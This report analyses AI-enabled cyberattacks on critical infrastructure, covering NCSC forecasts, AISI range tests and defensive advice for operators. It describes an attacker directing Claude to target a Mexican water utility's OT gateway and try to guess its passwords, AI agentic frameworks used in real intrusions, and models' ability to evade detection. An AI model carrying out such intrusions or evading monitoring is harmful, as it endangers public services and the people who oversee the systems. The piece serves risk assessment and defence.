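Real infrastructure operators do not always have an alert security team. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent teams of human testers to attack two critical infrastructure organisations with their consent. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the testers gained high-level control of both networks. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.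 Two organisations are too few to estimate a general detection rate, but the case shows that a simulation without defenders is not necessarily unrealistic.

The best evidence would come from tests on a range with defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommended this kind of test, and AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers but no people or systems to act on a warning.

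### Why reaching the controls is not enough

An intruder who reaches a plant's controls can send commands fairly easily, but predicting their physical effects requires engineering knowledge, often of that particular site. Plants may also have safety systems that work independently of the main controls, such as relief valves and automatic shutdowns. AISI did not mention any such systems in its April and May posts on Cooling Tower.

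Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes two cases that illustrate the difference. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration changed valve settings in the cooling system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The creators of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, apparently lacked comparable knowledge. The security vendor Darktrace found that a programming error made the malware delete itself, and that the part meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure did not work.

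AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model against Mexican government bodies, including the water utility in Monterrey. According to Dragos, an industrial security vendor, the attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the utility's OT as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to break in, but its attempts to guess passwords failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway. Claude helped with the move from IT towards OT, which a less knowledgeable attacker might not have considered, but the case provides no evidence that Claude could have damaged the plant.

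Frenos, another security vendor, tested the planning stage directly by giving 10 AI models information about industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported that three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36%.

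These figures are hard to use. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot compare the figures with AISI's results or work out why some frontier models did worse than an open-weight one. The models wrote plans but did not carry them out. Frenos also sells security products to the kind of operators its findings might alarm. However, it used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder thought a better setup could have improved their scores.

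AISI's simulations may understate the danger to infrastructure because an attacker may not have to cross an office network. Since at least March 2026, CISA and its partners have tracked a group they believe has links to Iran. The group uses manufacturers' own configuration software to connect to industrial controllers exposed to the internet, and does not need to exploit a flaw. It has reached equipment in US water and energy systems and altered the data operators see on their screens.

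Second, a failed attack on a real network can still do harm, unlike a failed run in a range. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so a clumsy attempt by an AI agent could interrupt a service even if the agent never gained control of the equipment.

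## What the NCSC now expects for national infrastructure

The NCSC's newest assessment of AI, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, examines current trends and projects the threat to 2028. The NCSC also published forecasts for that period in its Annual Review on 3 November 2026. The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), gives the broadest forecasts, and Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports those on infrastructure and hostile states. Earlier that year, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a further forecast about legacy technology in a lecture, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

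| Judgement | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| AI fundamentally changes what hostile actors want to achieve | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on CNI by 2028 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
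| China intends to use AI against CNI | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | 55% to 75% |

The forecast on legacy technology is probably the most relevant to OT, because so much OT is old. Its lower rating makes sense, because exploitation "at scale" would require many attacks, while a single ransomware attack would fulfil the forecast on CNI.

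### The two-year warning

The headline of *Cyber chief*, the NCSC's press release for the review, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". News outlets repeated this with varying degrees of certainty. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) gives no likelihood in its title but uses the word "likely" in the article.

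In a narrower formal judgement, the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. That leaves a 10% to 20% chance that no such attack takes place. On a literal reading, a failed attack would count, and so would one that locked a hospital's office computers without touching any OT. The forecast will also be far easier to meet if "AI-powered" covers malware that a model helped to write than if the malware has to use a model while it runs.

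The forecast 80% to 90% chance of at least one ransomware attack with AI-powered malware is consistent with such attacks being rare. Horne said the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting CNI and its supporting ecosystem between January and May 2026, Computer Weekly reported. At that rate of 40 a month, there would be about 1,040 incidents in the 26 months from November 2026 to the end of 2028. If incidents are independent, a rough calculation shows that only one in every 450 to 650 would need to be such an attack to produce the forecast probability. An individual operator can therefore infer very little about its own risk from the forecast.

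Ransomware is also mainly a criminal business, whereas Horne attributed three-quarters of the past year's attacks on CNI to hostile states. The NCSC's judgements about states are separate from its ransomware forecast, and none of them predicts an attack on CNI. States could use AI routinely for espionage alone. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Horne said that China "is best positioned to use AI" against British infrastructure and highly likely has the intent, but this describes a threat, not when China might act. Woollacott (2026) wrote in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that infrastructure was likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks, probably from Russia, China and other hostile states. This seems to merge the ransomware forecast with the judgements about states.

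Horne also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The phrase isn't on the yardstick, but the short timeframe should make the warning fairly easy to check. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant.

### How the earlier forecasts have fared

The forecasts of January 2024 covered two years at most and have expired. Those of May 2025 run to 2027.

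| Forecast | Stated probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Public data cannot settle it |
| 2024: attackers mainly improve existing methods | None given | Held |
| 2024: AI gives little or no help with lateral movement | None given | Out of date soon after it expired |
| 2024: only attackers with data, expertise and money make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Barriers now lower |
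| 2025: faster exploitation of known flaws adds to the threat to CNI, particularly OT | Highly likely | Officials' statements support it |
| 2025: AI helps skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days | Highly likely | Too early to score |
| 2025: critical systems become more exposed if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Too early to score |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | No clear case, but models are much closer |
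| 2025: technical surprise | Likely | Happened |

The NCSC was almost certain in 2024 that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, but its own totals do not show a rise. They are slightly lower than the almost 2,000 reports and 90 significant incidents that McFadden gave in May 2025. However, there is a gap between the two periods, and the NCSC may have classified incidents differently. The totals also include attacks that did not involve AI, so AI could have made some attacks worse while something else reduced the overall number.

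The prediction that attackers would mainly improve existing methods has been more accurate. In the 2026 review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with one of four familiar methods: exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services.

Operators who still rely on the lateral movement rating in the NCSC's 2024 table are using an outdated judgement. The rating ran only to January 2026, and by that April Mythos Preview could move through the whole of The Last Ones in AISI's tests. The rating may still have been right for the period it covered, because the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would gain in practice.

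The best support for the NCSC's 2025 prediction about critical national infrastructure is a June 2026 statement by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the alliance had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient, especially against critical systems built on legacy or unsupported technology. This is close to what the NCSC predicted, but outsiders have to rely on the agencies' own account.

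There is more evidence that AI can help find zero-days than that attackers are using it to do so. In late October 2026, governments and companies hurried to install updates after researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. A skilled attacker could presumably search for flaws the same way, but the discovery does not show that attackers were doing so.

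The judgement on fully automated attacks is the hardest to score. To prove it wrong, an attack would have to be advanced, run from start to finish without skilled human help, and hit a real target. Three kinds of evidence come close:

- In Zero Energy, the Astra models did advanced work with no human help, but in a simulation that gave them a foothold and had no live defenders.
- During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.
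- Criminals and states now use AI agents in real attacks, but against familiar weaknesses.

None of these clearly meets the description, and the forecast period has not ended. Even a clear case would not prove the NCSC wrong, because events with a 25% to 35% chance happen quite often. It is more useful to ask whether that estimate is still sensible. In December the NCSC called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. This does not contradict the 2025 forecast, which concerns what attackers will do rather than what models can do. But one of the main reasons to think the forecast attacks unlikely was that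 models could not carry them out, and that reason is now much weaker.

### Attacks seen so far

After the Five Eyes statement, software makers issued security fixes at record rates. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September 2026. In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found.

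Three weeks later, the NCSC's message changed. On 24 November it said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks could have increased from a small base without much effect on the total, or reports from September and October could have taken time to reach the NCSC. Without published figures, it is impossible to tell how large the rise was.

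The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that let an AI model run hacking tools, study the results and try again. Developers originally built them for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent and listed five others. It said attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. This supports the NCSC's suggestion in 2024 that attackers might come to need less expertise and money.

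These attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The frameworks' advantage is that they are fast, cheap and thorough. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agents were easy to detect, which agrees with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much worse at evading detection than at breaking in. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

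Organisations in "multiple sectors" had reported incidents, but in Martin's report of its warning, the NCSC did not identify any victim in UK infrastructure. In the best-known case, attackers breached the European Commission in October, reportedly using Artex.

The recent attacks on physical equipment that the NCSC has discussed publicly do not fill this gap. In October 2026 hackers turned up the temperature in supermarket refrigeration units in France, in attacks that also affected Britain. NCSC staff worked through the night to contact organisations with the vulnerable equipment. Horne said it was not an AI attack. The equipment was old, no longer received updates, and was connected directly to the internet with default passwords. The UK and EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had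 succeeded. ABC News does not mention any use of AI in that attack.

These cases show that infrastructure was vulnerable before AI agents became common. They also make the NCSC's forecasts more credible, because an agent that searches the internet for old equipment with default passwords would not need any of the skills the Astra models showed in Zero Energy.

### Who gains more from AI

NCSC officials have given different answers on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender's agent often has no such signal, because an absence of intrusions may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked.

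Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try another, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of the speed that AI offers.

Horne put more emphasis on AI's benefits for defenders. In November he said AI was helping developers find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Some large companies had released hundreds of fixes in a single update, he said, and Linux, a widely used operating system, had received over a thousand in one month. In Project DROMOS, the government used AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The NCSC is planning a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure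 and the wider economy. It also has £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

In the review, the NCSC said the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders, because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour, but that they would need investment and discipline to realise it. Chismon was describing the present and the near future, so he and the NCSC may both be right. But record levels of patching are weaker evidence for the defenders' side than they seem, because every fix also points attackers to a flaw. If AI doubles the number of fixes, organisations that install them promptly become safer, but those that cannot keep up have twice as many published flaws to worry about.

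Many OT operators cannot install patches quickly. Installing one may mean restarting a controller, and with it a pump, a furnace or part of a production line. Operators often have to wait for a planned shutdown and for the manufacturer to confirm that the patch works with the rest of the equipment. Chismon's post includes a framework for judging the risk of automating a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Automatically patching a water treatment controller would be risky on several of these criteria. If the patch failed, reinstalling the old software would not bring back improperly treated water that had already left the plant.

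The NCSC's reasons for optimism therefore apply only partly to OT. Operators may not be free to change the controllers they own, and older equipment often keeps few records of its activity. But normal behaviour can be easier to define than in an office, because industrial equipment tends to repeat the same commands all day. An AI system that only watches for unusual commands and alerts a person would use this repetition without risking an outage.

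### The advice of December 2026

On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the NCSC set out the agency's response in the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date, and that open models would likely reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so AISI's July estimate that open models lag by 4 to 7 months would put this between March and June 2027.

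The NCSC's first priority was the "internet-connected edge", the systems outsiders can reach directly. It told organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need internet access and to move many of the remaining systems behind identity checks or a virtual private network (VPN). They should continuously monitor whatever stays exposed and patch it "within hours (rather than days)". If they cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume an intruder may already be inside. For the rest of the network, the NCSC repeated familiar advice on strengthening logins, keeping tested backups, practising incident response and removing unsupported software.

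Infrastructure operators can follow more of this guidance than they might expect, because the "within hours" deadline applies to the network edge, not to every controller in a plant. An operator with a spare firewall or VPN gateway can patch one while the other carries the traffic. Taking a controller off the public internet requires no change to its software, and would have blocked the direct route into the refrigeration units and into the US controllers that the Iran-linked group reached.

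Some sites need remote access, such as unstaffed pumping stations or sites with equipment that the manufacturer maintains remotely. A VPN is much safer than an open connection, but it is an obvious target, and a bad patch could cut the operator off from the site. Staff need a way to run the equipment locally before they can patch the VPN as quickly as the NCSC wants.

Replacing old equipment will take much longer. A utility may need years to pay for new controllers, test them and schedule the shutdowns. Until then, it has to isolate the old ones. It also has to monitor them carefully, because an active scan can disrupt fragile equipment. Operators may eventually have to update encryption as well. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed in December that AI had found new weaknesses in cryptography now in use, though the agency saw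 no immediate threat.

A secure edge would not have stopped the models in Zero Energy, which started inside the network, and would not stop an intruder who gets in by phishing. Infrastructure operators therefore need to treat the connections between office IT and OT much like the edge, by keeping them as few as possible, monitoring them constantly, and having a tested way to cut them while the plant keeps running.
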